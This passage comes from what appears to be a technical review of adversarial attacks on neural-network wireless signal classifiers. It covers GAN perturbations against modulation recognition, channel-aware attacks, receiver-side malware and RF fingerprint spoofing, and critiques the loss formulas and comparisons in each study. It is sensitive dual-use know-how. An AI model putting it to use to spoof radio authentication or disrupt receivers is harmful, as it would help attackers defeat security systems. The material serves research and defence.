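The discriminator is a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. It receives either a perturbation or a vector of Gaussian noise. Bahramali and colleagues matched the mean and standard deviation of the noise to those of the perturbations. Because this leaves little difference in power, the discriminator has to rely on the shape of the distribution.

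They tested this part of the attack only on the autoencoder, at a PSR of −6 dB, and measured the discriminator by its F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged vectors that really were perturbations and the share of perturbations that the discriminator flagged. Guessing scores about 0.5. With no Gaussian term in the generator's loss, the discriminator scored 0.99. A weight of 50 on the term lowered this to 0.61 and weakened the attack slightly. A weight of 500 lowered it to 0.53 but made the attack much weaker, though still harmful.

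It is unclear how far this result applies to modulation classifiers. A perturbation against the autoencoder has only 14 real numbers, compared with 256 for a RadioML window, and a longer vector gives a detector more evidence. A larger detector, trained after the generator was finished, might also do better than the one trained alongside the generator. But a detector in a real receiver would have to find the perturbation beneath a signal and noise, which is harder than detecting it alone.

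A Gaussian shape doesn't hide the perturbation's power either. At a PSR of −6 dB, the perturbation is stronger than the noise whenever the SNR is above 6 dB, and the experiments went up to 14 dB. A receiver with a record of its usual noise level could detect the increase.

### Attack strength without a defence

Against VT-CNN2, Bahramali and colleagues found that their generator did not significantly improve on Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation, which is one fixed waveform. They compared the two on signals with an SNR of 10 dB, at PSRs from −20 to −10 dB. In an earlier preprint of the paper, they wrote that the generator had no advantage when the receiver had no defence. The generator did slightly better than the fixed waveform on OFDM and clearly better on the autoencoder. They attribute such gains to training a network with momentum, which is less likely to get stuck at a poor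 solution than adjusting a single waveform directly.

The generator for modulation recognition has about 6.5 million weights and took 5 seconds to train, while the single waveform of 256 numbers took 20 seconds.

They also tested the attack using surrogate models. For modulation recognition, the surrogate was a fully connected network with four hidden layers, unlike the convolutional VT-CNN2. The attack was slightly weaker on all three tasks but still degraded performance. The attacker had training data from the same distribution as the target's, so the experiment tests transfer to an unfamiliar network but not to signals from a different distribution.

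### Subtracting the perturbation

If varying the perturbation does not strengthen the attack, any benefit must appear when the receiver defends itself. A receiver can estimate a fixed perturbation using pilot signals, which it knows in advance. It subtracts the pilot from each received signal, leaving the perturbation and some noise, and averages the results. Bahramali and colleagues used 10,000 pilots, enough to reduce the noise power in the average by 40 dB.

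VT-CNN2 had an accuracy of 0.69 without an attack. With subtraction in place, the single universal perturbation lowered this only to 0.67, while the generator lowered it to 0.23.

The gap between 0.67 and 0.23 overstates the generator's advantage, because the defender facing the fixed waveform subtracted an estimate of that waveform. The defender facing the generator knew only its architecture, trained another copy on the same data, and subtracted one of that copy's outputs. Bahramali and colleagues report that this subtraction made the attack more effective than it was with no defence.

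Simple algebra suggests why. Suppose that the attacker's perturbation and the defender's both have power p, and that their correlation is ρ. After the subtraction, the remaining power is

p + p − 2ρp = 2p(1 − ρ)

If the attacker's and defender's waveforms are uncorrelated, subtracting one from the other leaves a remainder with twice the power of the original attack. Subtracting a waveform is also equivalent to adding it half a cycle out of phase, and the defender's generator has learned to produce waveforms that fool the classifier at any phase, so the subtraction acts as a second attack. The accuracy of 0.23 therefore reflects both the attack and the harmful defence, and it would have been higher if the receiver had done nothing.

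Tests against a simpler defender give better evidence that variety in the generator's outputs matters. This defender knew nothing about the generator and subtracted an average taken over 10,000 pilots, as it would against a fixed waveform. The defence helped at first, which meant that the generator's outputs were too similar. It stopped working when Bahramali and colleagues added the distance term to the training loss.

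They also tested a defender with an exact copy of the attacker's generator, including its weights, which they consider unrealistic. This defender removed the effect of the attack. They do not suggest that the defender knew which random vector z the attacker had drawn. Subtracting a different output of the same generator reduces the power only if ρ is above one half, so the generator's outputs must have been strongly correlated. This generator seems to have been trained without the distance term, so it is unclear whether a copy would help against the more varied generator trained with it.

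The averaging defence is also hard to reconcile with the random phase. If a fixed waveform arrived at a new random phase with every pilot, it would average to almost nothing, leaving the defender nothing to subtract. For the defence to work as reported, either the phase must have stayed the same from pilot to pilot or the defender must have aligned the pilots before averaging, and Bahramali and colleagues don't explain which. If the phase did change each time, the fixed waveform would be much harder to remove than their figures suggest, and the generator's advantage would shrink.

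### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

In adversarial training, the defender adds perturbed signals with their correct labels to the classifier's training set. Bahramali and colleagues used the waveform estimated from pilots to defend against the fixed attack, and the outputs of a defender's own generator with the same architecture to defend against the generator. It is much easier to train a network to resist one waveform than a large family of them. After this training, the fixed attack no longer affected the autoencoder, but the generator still raised its block-error rate, the share of messages it decoded wrongly, by four orders of magnitude at a PSR of −6 dB.

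An autoencoder rarely makes errors when the noise is low, so the absolute increase in errors is smaller than that factor suggests. For example, if the autoencoder starts at one error in a million messages, an increase of four orders of magnitude raises the rate to one in a hundred.

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise during training, then classifies several noisy copies of each received signal and abstains if the results do not agree strongly enough. At the best setting Bahramali and colleagues tried on modulation recognition, the smoothed classifier labeled 49.76% of the signals and got 89.99% of those right. It therefore labeled about 45% of all signals correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary classifier without an attack.

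They conclude that the defence is impractical, which seems right for a link that must decode every message. But a receiver that only needs to identify a modulation can often wait for another window, so abstaining would do much less harm than giving a wrong answer.

### Malware inside the receiver

Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues placed the attacker in a software-defined radio, a receiver that does in software much of what older radios did in circuits. Malware in the receiver intercepts the digital samples after the analog-to-digital converter, adds G(z), and passes the result to the modulation classifier. It can also submit signals to the classifier and observe its outputs. Their work does not cover how the malware gets into the receiver.

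This position removes nearly every difficulty of a radio attack. The malware has access to the start of each window, and nothing distorts the perturbation on its way to the classifier. The malware also has access to the signal x, so it could tailor each perturbation to the signal, but the generator does not use x. The stated benefit of leaving x out is speed, because the malware can prepare perturbations in advance.

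An intruder with this much control might not need a perturbation. Malware that can rewrite the classifier's input could perhaps also rewrite its output, or copy its weights and mount a white-box attack. A small perturbation makes sense mainly if the malware can access only the samples, or if another program checks the samples for tampering.

### The printed loss of the Wasserstein GAN

Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator D outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Differences in the average score estimate the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Their discriminator compares clean signals with perturbed ones, whereas Bahramali and colleagues compared perturbations with noise. The losses are

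L_D = D(x + G(z)) − D(x)

L₁ = −D(x + G(z))

L₂ = CE( f(x + G(z)), y )

L_G = L₁ / (2σ₁²) + L₂ / (2σ₂²) + log(σ₁σ₂)

CE is the cross-entropy and y is now the true class. Minimising L₁ makes perturbed signals resemble clean ones, and L₂ is meant to cause misclassification. Training also adjusts σ₁ and σ₂, so the researcher doesn't have to balance the two aims by hand.

L₂ has the wrong sign as printed. It equals −log q, where q is the classifier's probability for the true class, so a generator that minimised it would help the classifier. The same formula appears in the first author's other accounts of the work. In slides for a talk, Freitas (2022) wrote the term as −Σ yᵢ log fᵢ(x + G(z)), also to be minimised. A doctoral thesis, Freitas de Araujo Filho (2023), *Towards Intelligent Security Mechanisms for Connected Things*, reprints the paper with the loss unchanged.

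The experiments probably used a different loss from the one printed in the paper, because the attack lowered accuracy more than Gaussian noise of the same power did. The program may have maximised the cross-entropy or compared the output with a wrong label. The paper does not link to code that would show which loss was used.

Reversing the sign would not be a complete repair, because of the way the loss learns its weights. For a fixed L₂, setting the derivative with respect to σ₂ to zero gives

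−L₂/σ₂³ + 1/σ₂ = 0, so σ₂² = L₂

This has a solution only if L₂ is positive. With the sign reversed, L₂ would be negative, and training could lower the total loss without limit by shrinking σ₂ towards zero. The term −log(1 − q), which Mopuri and colleagues used in NAG, is never negative and would avoid this problem.

L₁ has the same weakness even as printed. Adding a constant to every score of D leaves L_D unchanged, so L_D does not determine the sign of D(x + G(z)). If the sign is positive, L₁ is negative and σ₁ can shrink without limit. Early stopping or an implementation detail may have prevented this.

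There is a separate problem with the claim that the attack needs only the classifier's final decisions. VT-CNN2 computes a probability for every class, but Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues define f(x + G(z)) as the predicted label alone. The label changes only when the signal crosses a decision boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and no gradient passes back through the classifier to the generator. The cross-entropy also breaks down, because if the label is written as a one-hot vector, the loss is zero when the label is correct and infinite when it is wrong.

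An attacker can train without the classifier's gradients by estimating a direction from many queries or by training a surrogate on the classifier's answers. The paper describes neither method, and the thesis adds no explanation. The formula in the slides requires a probability for each class, which suggests that the program may have used VT-CNN2's full output and its gradients. If so, the training was white-box, and the results would not support the claim of a decision-only attack.

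### Accuracy and speed of the Wasserstein GAN

The main results are for perturbations as strong as the noise, a PNR of 0 dB.

| SNR | PSR | Reported reduction in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 37% |
| 0 dB | 0 dB | 56% |
| −10 dB | 10 dB | 7% |

The largest reduction in accuracy came from a perturbation with as much power as the signal. At an SNR of −10 dB, a perturbation much stronger than the signal reduced accuracy only slightly. Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues explain that VT-CNN2 classifies only about 22% of these signals correctly even without an attack, so its outputs are of little use for training the generator. Accuracy also has little room to fall, since guessing among eleven classes would be right about 9% of the time.

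They do not state whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points. If the reductions are in points, accuracy at −10 dB fell from 22% to 15%, and the evasion rate was at least 7/22, or about 32%. The attack can then look like a failure when measured by the drop in accuracy, or a moderate success when measured by the evasion rate.

Some of the damage comes from the perturbation's power alone, since even Gaussian noise at a PNR of 0 dB would double the noise power and lower the SNR by 3 dB. The published results compare the generator with such noise only for signals at an SNR of 10 dB, where the generator did much more damage than the noise. At the other two SNRs, readers cannot tell how much of the reduction came from the shape of the perturbation.

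At an SNR of 10 dB, Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues also found their attack stronger than the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and of Sadeghi and Larsson. This conflicts with the results of Bahramali and colleagues, whose generator had no clear advantage over Sadeghi and Larsson's waveform against the same classifier at the same SNR. Sadeghi and Larsson reported that their waveform halved VT-CNN2's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB. From a starting accuracy of 69%, that is a loss of about 35 points, very close to 37. Any advantage in strength is probably small and may depend on how each group reimplemented the older attack.

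The claimed speedup rests on a doubtful comparison. The generator took 0.698 milliseconds for each perturbation, compared with 234 milliseconds for Sadeghi and Larsson's method, which gives the reported factor of 335, and about 20 seconds for that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. But the two slower times are close to what Sadeghi and Larsson reported for building one universal waveform by each method, which the attacker does only once. The comparison therefore seems to set the time to build one attack against the time to run another, and it leaves out the time to train the GAN. Bahramali and colleagues gave no running time for the single waveform because it is built only once.

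Their own generator took 0.234 microseconds per perturbation, and the Wasserstein GAN took about 3,000 times as long. Both networks are modest in size, so the gap is probably due more to batching and how the time was measured than to their designs.

### The classes and the missing parts of the radio link

Both groups trained and tested on all eleven modulations. Bahramali and colleagues used half of RadioML for training and half for testing, and Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues kept 20% for testing. For the autoencoder and OFDM, Bahramali and colleagues drew random messages for both training and testing. The test signals were new but came from the same classes as the training signals, so neither study provides evidence about unseen source classes. Both also report accuracy averaged over the modulations, which can hide a class that resists the attack completely, as the signals of a dominant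 label would.

Both groups also added their perturbations after the simulated fading and clock drift had been applied to RadioML's signals, so the perturbations did not undergo those distortions. Bahramali and colleagues modelled the whole channel between the attacker's antenna and the receiver as a single random phase. They acknowledge that the attack still needs tests on real wireless systems, and Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues left transmission over the air to future work.

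On a real link, the phase would drift even within a single window. Two 2.4 GHz oscillators that differ by one part in a million are 2.4 kHz apart. At a million samples per second, this offset rotates the perturbation by about 110 degrees over a 128-sample window. The attacker would also have to estimate the loss along both radio paths to reach a chosen PSR at the receiver.

Timing may be a greater problem for a generator than for a fixed waveform. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation tolerated circular shifts, so an attacker could transmit it on repeat without knowing where the receiver's windows begin. An attacker who generates a new waveform for each window loses this tolerance, because a misaligned window contains the end of one perturbation and the start of another. The attacker could repeat each waveform for a while before switching, but this would give the receiver more time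 to estimate it. Neither group tested misaligned windows. Later work, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, addressed how the perturbation is distorted on its way to the receiver. That paper keeps a discriminator for Gaussian noise and adds knowledge of the channel's distribution.

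## Simulated attacks through a modelled radio channel

Bahramali and colleagues reduced the channel between attacker and receiver to one random rotation. Other groups modelled fading, echoes or loss with distance, and some trained their generators to work despite these effects. None of the studies in this section transmitted signals between real radios.

### What a channel does to a perturbation

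In the simplest model, the path from the attacker to the receiver multiplies the perturbation δ by a single complex number, hₐ = a·e^{jφ}. The factor a scales the perturbation, and the angle φ rotates it.

Walls and buildings also reflect the wave, so several copies arrive with different delays. Sample m of the received perturbation is then

h₀δ[m − d₀] + h₁δ[m − d₁] + …

with one coefficient and one delay for each path. The copies reinforce some frequencies and cancel others, so the waveform arrives with a different shape.

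The size of a depends on distance, obstacles (shadowing) and fading, which is interference between reflections. In Rayleigh fading, no path dominates. Every angle φ is equally likely, and about one transmission in ten arrives more than 10 dB below the average power. In Rician fading, a steady direct path stands out from the reflections, so the channel varies less.

To prepare a generator G for this, the attacker draws a new random channel H at every training step and computes the gradient through it:

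max_G E_{z,H} [ Σ_y ℓ( f(y + H·G(z)), f(y) ) ]

This is Bahramali and colleagues' objective with H in place of the single rotation.

Training over random channel phases can't recover what an attacker would gain by knowing the phase. For a weak perturbation, the shift in any class's score is roughly proportional to a·cos(φ + φ₀), where φ₀ depends on the signal and the waveform. This cosine averages to zero over a full circle of phases, so a perturbation of unknown phase pushes a given signal towards a wrong answer about as often as it pushes it away. It can still cause errors, because a signal near a boundary needs only one push in the wrong direction, and stronger perturbations have effects that this approximation leaves out.

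### A sender that disguises its own signal

The phase problem largely disappears when the sender perturbs its own transmission. In *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied a transmitter that hides its modulation from an eavesdropper while the intended receiver still decodes the message. The signal and perturbation leave the same antenna and take the same path, so the eavesdropper receives h(x + δ) + n. The channel scales and rotates both equally, preserving the PSR and the angle between them.

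The CrCu-SFAA generator takes a vector of Gaussian noise and a class label and produces a perturbation of 128 complex samples. The attacker knows the label because a sender knows its own modulation. The program then takes the Fourier transform of the perturbation, sets every frequency outside the signal's band to zero, transforms the result back and clips its amplitude. With eight samples per symbol, 31 of the 128 frequencies remain. The sender can prepare a library of perturbations for each modulation and add them as it transmits.

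The loss has two equally weighted parts:

L_f = −log₁₀(1 − q_y)

L_d = ( |Σδ_I| + |Σδ_Q| ) / 2L

Here q_y is the classifier's probability for the true class y, and L is the number of samples. L_f is the loss that Mopuri and colleagues used in NAG, apart from the base of the logarithm. Zhang, Fu and colleagues describe L_d as keeping the average absolute value of the perturbation small, but the printed formula sums the samples before taking the absolute value, so it only penalises a constant offset. A strong waveform whose positive and negative parts cancel would score zero, so only the clipping would limit its strength. Neither term uses a discriminator, although the design draws on GANs.

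The training and test signals use the eight digital modulations of RadioML, simulated at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. The channel has a direct path and an echo 0.3 microseconds later, or about 2.4 samples. Its Rician factor is 10, so the steady part has ten times the power of the scattered part. The largest frequency shift is 2 Hz, which changes the phase by about a hundredth of a degree over one window. This channel is milder than one with Rayleigh fading.

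CrCu-SFAA lowered the accuracy of the target classifier, DeepModNet, more than a single universal perturbation did. FGSM and PGD, which compute a new perturbation for each signal, lowered it further. The methods only began to differ at an SNR of about −8 dB, because the channel masked the perturbations below that.

CrCu-SFAA's advantage over the universal perturbation may come from using the label rather than from training over channels. It can use a different waveform for each modulation, while the universal perturbation had to be the same for all eight. A separate universal perturbation for each class would have been a fairer baseline, but the comparison didn't include one. A difference in power is an unlikely explanation, since the two methods changed the signal by similar amounts.

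The frequency filter had a clearer effect. About 8% of CrCu-SFAA's energy lay outside the signal's band, compared with at least 44% for the other three methods. Clipping probably accounts for that 8%, because it follows the filter and puts some high frequencies back. Wen and colleagues showed that a perturbation inside the band also survives a receiver's filtering much better than one outside it. None of the perturbations added at the transmitter raised the bit error rate much in this simulation, so the intended receiver could still read the message.

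The noise vectors, signal windows and channel draws were new at test time, but the classifier and all eight classes were the same as in training. The same authors also built a version without a generator, which optimises one perturbation per signal. These perturbations cut accuracy to between 5% and 14% on the network they were computed for, but only to between 26% and 41% on four others. They did not run this test on CrCu-SFAA, so it's unclear whether the generator's attacks would weaken as much on other networks.

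### An intruder who knows only the channel's distribution

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023), Sujata Sinha and Alkan Soysal studied the harder case of an intruder. Their attacker knows the target classifier, its training data and the channel's statistics, called channel distribution information (CDI), but not the channel's state at the moment of attack. The generator receives only noise, and each output passes through a random channel before it reaches the classifier or a discriminator.

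One discriminator compares the received perturbation with Gaussian noise, much as Bahramali and colleagues' discriminator did with the transmitted perturbation. A second compares the received perturbation with gradient perturbations computed for the current batch of signals with no channel applied. The aim is for the generator's output, after passing through the channel, to resemble the perturbation an attacker would have chosen without a channel.

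The two requirements conflict, because a gradient perturbation has a structure that Gaussian noise lacks. Sinha and Soysal gave the second discriminator fifty times the weight of the first. They trained both to an F1 score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But the discriminators' learning rate was a thousand times lower than the generator's, so they may have scored 0.5 because they learned too slowly rather than because the perturbation was hard to recognise.

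They tested the attack on RadioML signals at an SNR of 10 dB against VT-CNN2, with Rayleigh fading, shadowing and path loss. They mainly compared it with attacks that used maximum received perturbation power (MRPP), a method by Kim and colleagues. If the attacker knows the channel, MRPP multiplies each sample of the perturbation by the complex conjugate of the channel coefficient h. This cancels the channel's phase rotation because h·h* = |h|² is a positive real number. If the attacker knows only the channel distribution, MRPP repeats this calculation for randomly drawn channels and takes the first principal component of the results.

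Sinha and Soysal applied MRPP to a universal gradient perturbation and to Bahramali and colleagues' generator, and the two performed about equally. The CDI-aware GAN lowered the classifier to the same accuracy with about 3 dB less PNR, or half the power, which is a clear gain for an attack that must stay hidden. This result is the best evidence in this group of studies that training a generator through the channel works better than correcting for the channel afterwards.

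How the generator achieves this is less clear. Sinha and Soysal write the channel as a diagonal matrix, with a coefficient hᵢ drawn from the distribution for each sample in the window. They don't state whether the coefficients within a window are independent. If they are, Rayleigh fading turns each received sample hᵢδᵢ into Gaussian noise with variance |δᵢ|², whatever phase the attacker chose. The attacker would then control only how the power is spread over the window. The generator could gain by concentrating its power in short bursts, but training could not make the received waveform follow a gradient.

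If one coefficient applies to the whole window, it only rotates and scales the waveform. This second reading is closer to most real links. At 2.4 GHz, a receiver's motion at 30 metres per second shifts the frequency by at most 240 Hz, so the channel's phase changes by no more than about 11 degrees in 128 microseconds.

The test used new noise vectors and new channel draws from the training distribution. It used the usual RadioML classes and the same classifier the generator was trained against.

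### The same generator as a defence

Sinha and Soysal also used a CDI-aware GAN for adversarial training, with a generator whose architecture differed from the attacker's. The retrained classifier resisted the CDI-aware attack and the two MRPP attacks, and its overall accuracy rose. Training on gradient perturbations or on the outputs of Bahramali and colleagues' generator gave little protection against the CDI-aware attack.

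This asymmetry is useful to a defender, though the MRPP attacks partly resembled the examples used to retrain the classifier. The second discriminator had pushed those examples towards gradient perturbations, and one of the MRPP attacks starts from such perturbations. Sinha and Soysal do not report whether the attacker retrained its generator against the hardened classifier. An attacker who can compute the target's gradients would normally retrain the generator, and the defence might then look weaker.

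They also tried Gaussian smoothing, adding noisy copies of each signal to the training set. With the right noise level, it countered the attack at PNRs up to 0 dB. They consider it impractical because finding that level requires knowing the channel between the attacker and the receiver.

### Distance between attacker and receiver

An attacker chooses the power at its own antenna, not at the receiver's, so comparing attacks at equal received PNR hides the problem of estimating the loss between them. In the same year, Sinha and Soysal examined what happens when the attacker misjudges this loss, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*. They used the gradient-based MRPP attack, not the GAN, again on VT-CNN2 and RadioML at an SNR of 10 dB.

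In the model, received power falls as 1/d^γ, where d is the distance in multiples of a reference distance and γ is 2 in free space and usually larger among buildings. The attacker set its transmit power so that its signal would arrive at a PNR of 0 dB if d were 10 and γ were 2.7, but the true distance then varied.

| True distance | Power needed for a PNR of 0 dB | Power the attacker used | Error |
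|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 4 dB | 28 dB too strong |
| 4 | −7 dB | 4 dB | 11 dB too strong |
| 10 | 4 dB | 4 dB | none |
| 64 | 26 dB | 4 dB | 22 dB too weak |
| 100 | 30 dB | 4 dB | 26 dB too weak |

When the actual distance was 20 or 100 instead of the assumed 10, the attack failed to fool the classifier at intended PNRs of 0 dB or less. Even doubling the distance weakens the perturbation by about 8 dB, because the loss grows by a factor of 2^2.7, or 6.5. At distances shorter than assumed, the attack succeeded but was strong enough to be noticeable. The attack also failed when the path-loss exponent γ was 4 instead of the assumed 2.7, because the perturbation arrived 13 dB too weak.

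An attacker who knew the exact channel and had enough power could correct for all of this. Sinha and Soysal conclude that attacks based on channel statistics are not robust and are likely to fail without a precise estimate of distance.

The result should also hold for generators, although none was tested. Path loss multiplies the whole waveform by one number, and without that number a generator can't set the right power any better than MRPP can. Training over many distances would help only by making the attack too strong at short distances. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic for a fixed receiver, because an attacker could read its distance from a map. The path-loss exponent and the shadowing are harder to determine. If the spread of 8 in the shadowing model is in decibels, as is usual, a typical obstacle has about as much effect as doubling the distance.

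### Spoofing with two cooperating radios

A spoofing attacker needs no synchronisation, but its whole signal must look like the legitimate transmitter's when it reaches the receiver, even though the two signals cross different channels. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, proposed splitting a GAN between two radios to learn this difference. They extended the work to several antennas in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (2020).

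The attackers' transmitter holds the generator. Their own receiver, placed near the target receiver, holds the discriminator. Training repeats four steps:

1. The attackers' receiver records signals from the legitimate transmitter and from its partner, which marks its own signals with a flag.
2. It trains the discriminator to tell the two sources apart.
3. It sends its decision on each signal back to its partner as a single bit.
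4. The partner updates the generator to cause more wrong decisions, then transmits new signals.

All signals reach the discriminator through a simulated Rayleigh channel, so the generator learns to account for the channel without estimating it. The attackers also do not need to know the modulation.

Shi and colleagues do not explain how one bit per signal can train the generator. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, and the same problem arises in Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues' decision-only attack. The attackers could send the discriminator's gradients to the transmitter or keep a copy of the discriminator there, but either would take more than one bit. Shi and colleagues' remedy for vanishing gradients, as printed, has no effect because it drops a term that does not depend on the generator, instead of making the usual switch to log D(G(z)).

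The target receiver has a separate classifier that labels each signal as coming from the legitimate transmitter or not. It was trained on 1,000 signals, each containing four QPSK symbols, and misclassified 7.34% of legitimate signals and 7.86% of random signals from other transmitters. The simplest spoofing attack, transmitting random signals, therefore succeeded 7.86% of the time. Replaying a recorded legitimate signal succeeded 36.2% of the time. The GAN attack succeeded 76.2% of the time when every radio had one antenna.

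Adding antennas to the attackers' transmitter raised the GAN attack's success rate to 88.6% with two and 100% with three or four. Adding antennas to the receiver lowered it. With four antennas at the receiver and one at the legitimate transmitter, the attack succeeded 62.0% of the time when the attackers' transmitter had one antenna and 81.2% when it had four. When every radio had four antennas, the GAN attack succeeded 80.8% of the time and replay 69.8%, reducing the GAN's lead from 40 percentage points to 11.

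The discriminator belongs to the attackers, so an attack that succeeds against the target receiver has transferred between models. The discriminator and the target's classifier were trained separately, on signals received at different places. The transfer is still fairly easy, because both are plain fully connected networks with three hidden layers, and the attackers' receiver was only 0.1 units from the target on a link 10 units long. The target's classifier was also trained to reject only random signals, with no replayed or generated signals in its training data.

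The simulated signature is also simple. Each device and each channel adds a phase shift, and the channel sets the strength, so with one antenna a transmitter's signature is little more than a phase and an amplitude. Because the four phases of QPSK are 90 degrees apart, the attacker only has to match the phase up to a multiple of 90 degrees. Real devices leave subtler traces, such as distortion from the power amplifier, and the results provide little evidence about whether a GAN could copy those.

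### Moving the transmitter

Shi and colleagues placed the legitimate transmitter at (0, 0), the target receiver at (10, 0) and the attackers' transmitter at (0, 10). They then moved the attackers' transmitter to other positions, either training a new generator there or keeping the old one.

| Position of the attackers' transmitter | Success after training there | Success after training at (0, 10) and moving |
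|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 98.6% | not tested |
| (0, 10) | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| (0, 11) | not tested | 65.2% |
| (0, 15) | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| (0, 20) | 54.6% | 56.2% |

Moving by a single unit reduced the attack's effect by 11 points, more than the next nine units combined. A more likely reason than weaker reception is that the generator had learned the phase of one particular channel, which the move changed. The average power at the receiver fell by only about 0.4 dB, which can hardly explain the loss.

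At (0, 20), training a new generator brought no benefit. The rates seem to be based on 500 signals each, so the difference between 54.6% and 56.2% could easily be due to chance. The limit there is probably power, because the attackers' signal arrives with a fifth of the legitimate signal's average power and they are not allowed to transmit with more. The moved generator's rate was still well above the 36.2% of a replay attack from the original position.

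They also moved the attackers' receiver to various points up to 10 units from the target. Success ranged from 60.6% to 97.8% and did not fall steadily with distance. This scatter suggests that the result depends heavily on the channel drawn for each position, though a table of single runs is not enough to measure how heavily.

These experiments tested new noise vectors, a new model, a new receiving position and, in the right-hand column, a new transmitting position. They did not test a new class, because the attackers had recordings of the transmitter they imitated.

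### Copying a device's fingerprint

In *Colluding RF Fingerprint Impersonation Attack Based on Generative Adversarial Network*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) aimed to imitate the hardware flaws themselves. A second radio, the colluder, receives signals from both the legitimate device and the attacker, compares their features and reports the difference. The attacker's generator then adjusts its signal until the colluder can no longer distinguish the two. This adjustment also compensates for the flaws of the attacker's own hardware, which would otherwise show in the imitation. In simulation, the attack worked over a block-fading channel, which stays constant for a stretch of transmission and then changes.

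Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, credit the 2022 attack with a success rate above 90% but object to its assumption that a signal that fools the colluder will also fool the legitimate receiver. This assumption rarely holds when there are echoes, because the two are in different places and receive through different channels. The objection applies equally to the attack by Shi and colleagues, who put their receiver right beside the target for this reason.

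The solution of Xu, Li and colleagues exploits the defender's own attempt to remove the channel. Some receivers identify devices by a feature that is meant to be the same everywhere. One such feature starts from the logarithm of the received power spectrum, which turns the channel's effect from a product into a sum:

log P(ω) = constant + 2 log|S(ω)| + 2 log|H(ω)|

S is the transmitted spectrum, including its flaws, and H is the channel. Subtracting the mean is supposed to leave only the device's part. If the resulting feature is the same at the colluder and the receiver, a forgery that passes at the colluder will also pass at the receiver, and the channel no longer offers protection.

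As printed, the subtraction fully removes the channel's effect only if the channel has no echoes. In that case |H(ω)| is the same at every frequency, so its logarithm is a constant and subtracting the mean removes it. With echoes, |H(ω)| varies across the band, and this variation remains after the subtraction. Xu, Li and colleagues justify the step by saying that the channel stays constant during a short preamble, but a channel that is constant in time can still affect some frequencies more than others.

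They replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a random code and reconstructs the signal from that code. They argue that the fingerprints are so distinctive that a GAN's discriminator soon separates real signals from generated ones with full confidence, which leaves the generator with nothing to learn from. Their loss instead rewards signals that have features similar to the target's and produce the desired classifier output. In simulations with noise, echoes and motion, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time under most conditions.

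That figure depends on the colluder having the receiver's feature extractor and classifier, including the weights, which is more inside knowledge than Shi and colleagues assumed. Xu, Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a surrogate instead. Their test used a new channel with the same model, whereas Shi and colleagues tested a new model at a position with nearly the same channel. In both fingerprint studies, the colluder had to hear the device that the attacker imitated, so neither study tested a transmitter missing from the training data.

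### Feeding the channel to the generator

*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) makes the current channel an input to the generator, so the generator no longer has to find one waveform for all channels. The target is a wireless autoencoder, as it was for Bahramali and colleagues. The simulation has four receivers, four attackers and a transmitter with 16 antennas. Each attacker also has 16 antennas and directs its signal at one receiver.

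Each message carries four bits and takes 16 time slots. The channel changes independently from slot to slot, which would make a fixed waveform nearly useless, so the attackers estimate the channel in every slot and set their antennas so that the signals add up at the chosen receiver. The generator takes noise, the channel estimates and the antenna settings as input, and outputs a perturbation to match. A discriminator with the same channel information compares attacked signals with clean ones.

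A second network sets the attackers' transmit power. When four attackers transmit at once, some of each signal leaks to the other receivers, and the combined signal could reveal the attack. Finding the best power levels is an optimisation problem that would be slow to solve again whenever a receiver moved, so Jiang and colleagues solved it in advance for 100,000 arrangements and trained the network to predict the best levels from the receivers' positions.

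Their attack caused the most decoding failures of the six compared, succeeded most consistently across channels and changed the received signal least. One of the other five was itself a conditional GAN that adapts to the channel and filters out high frequencies. Causing more failures with a smaller change is a strong result if it holds up, but the success rate counts every decoding error, so it is not an evasion rate.

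The generator's loss, as printed, also has no term that rewards decoding errors. The generator minimises log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output for the attacked signal, and this rewards only resemblance to a clean signal. The discriminator has 16 outputs, one for each possible message, so the program may have used it as a stand-in for the decoder, but the formulas do not include this. When Jiang and colleagues tested the generator and the power control separately, the generator alone changed the signal less and caused fewer errors than the power control alone, as one would expect from training that favours concealment.

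They describe their attackers as "information-rich" and present the study as a worst case. The attackers are synchronised with the transmitter and track each receiver's position and the channel to it. An intruder would have little data for estimating the channel to a receiver that only listens.

The target is a learned receiver rather than a signal classifier, and its classes are 16 messages. The test used new noise, channels and receiver positions but kept the same decoder and messages.

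## Experiments with transmitted and physically injected signals

Some researchers have tested deceptive signals on real hardware, while others have altered recordings of real signals in software. A transmitted signal passes through an amplifier, two antennas and a receiver before it reaches the classifier, and each stage can distort a carefully shaped waveform. An alteration made in software skips these stages, even when the recording is of a real signal. Tests that run a generator on a small embedded processor measure its speed, not whether its output fools a receiver.

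Most of the radio experiments below concern device fingerprinting.

### An impersonator that learns from acceptance and rejection

*Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric, 2020) describes an attack on a neural network authenticator that decides whether a signal comes from any of several authorised transmitters. The attacker's radio distorts its own signal before sending it. After each attempt, the receiver returns one bit indicating whether it accepted the signal. The attacker also knows the authorised radios' modulation and pulse shape, but needs no recordings of their signals and no access to the authenticator's weights or scores.

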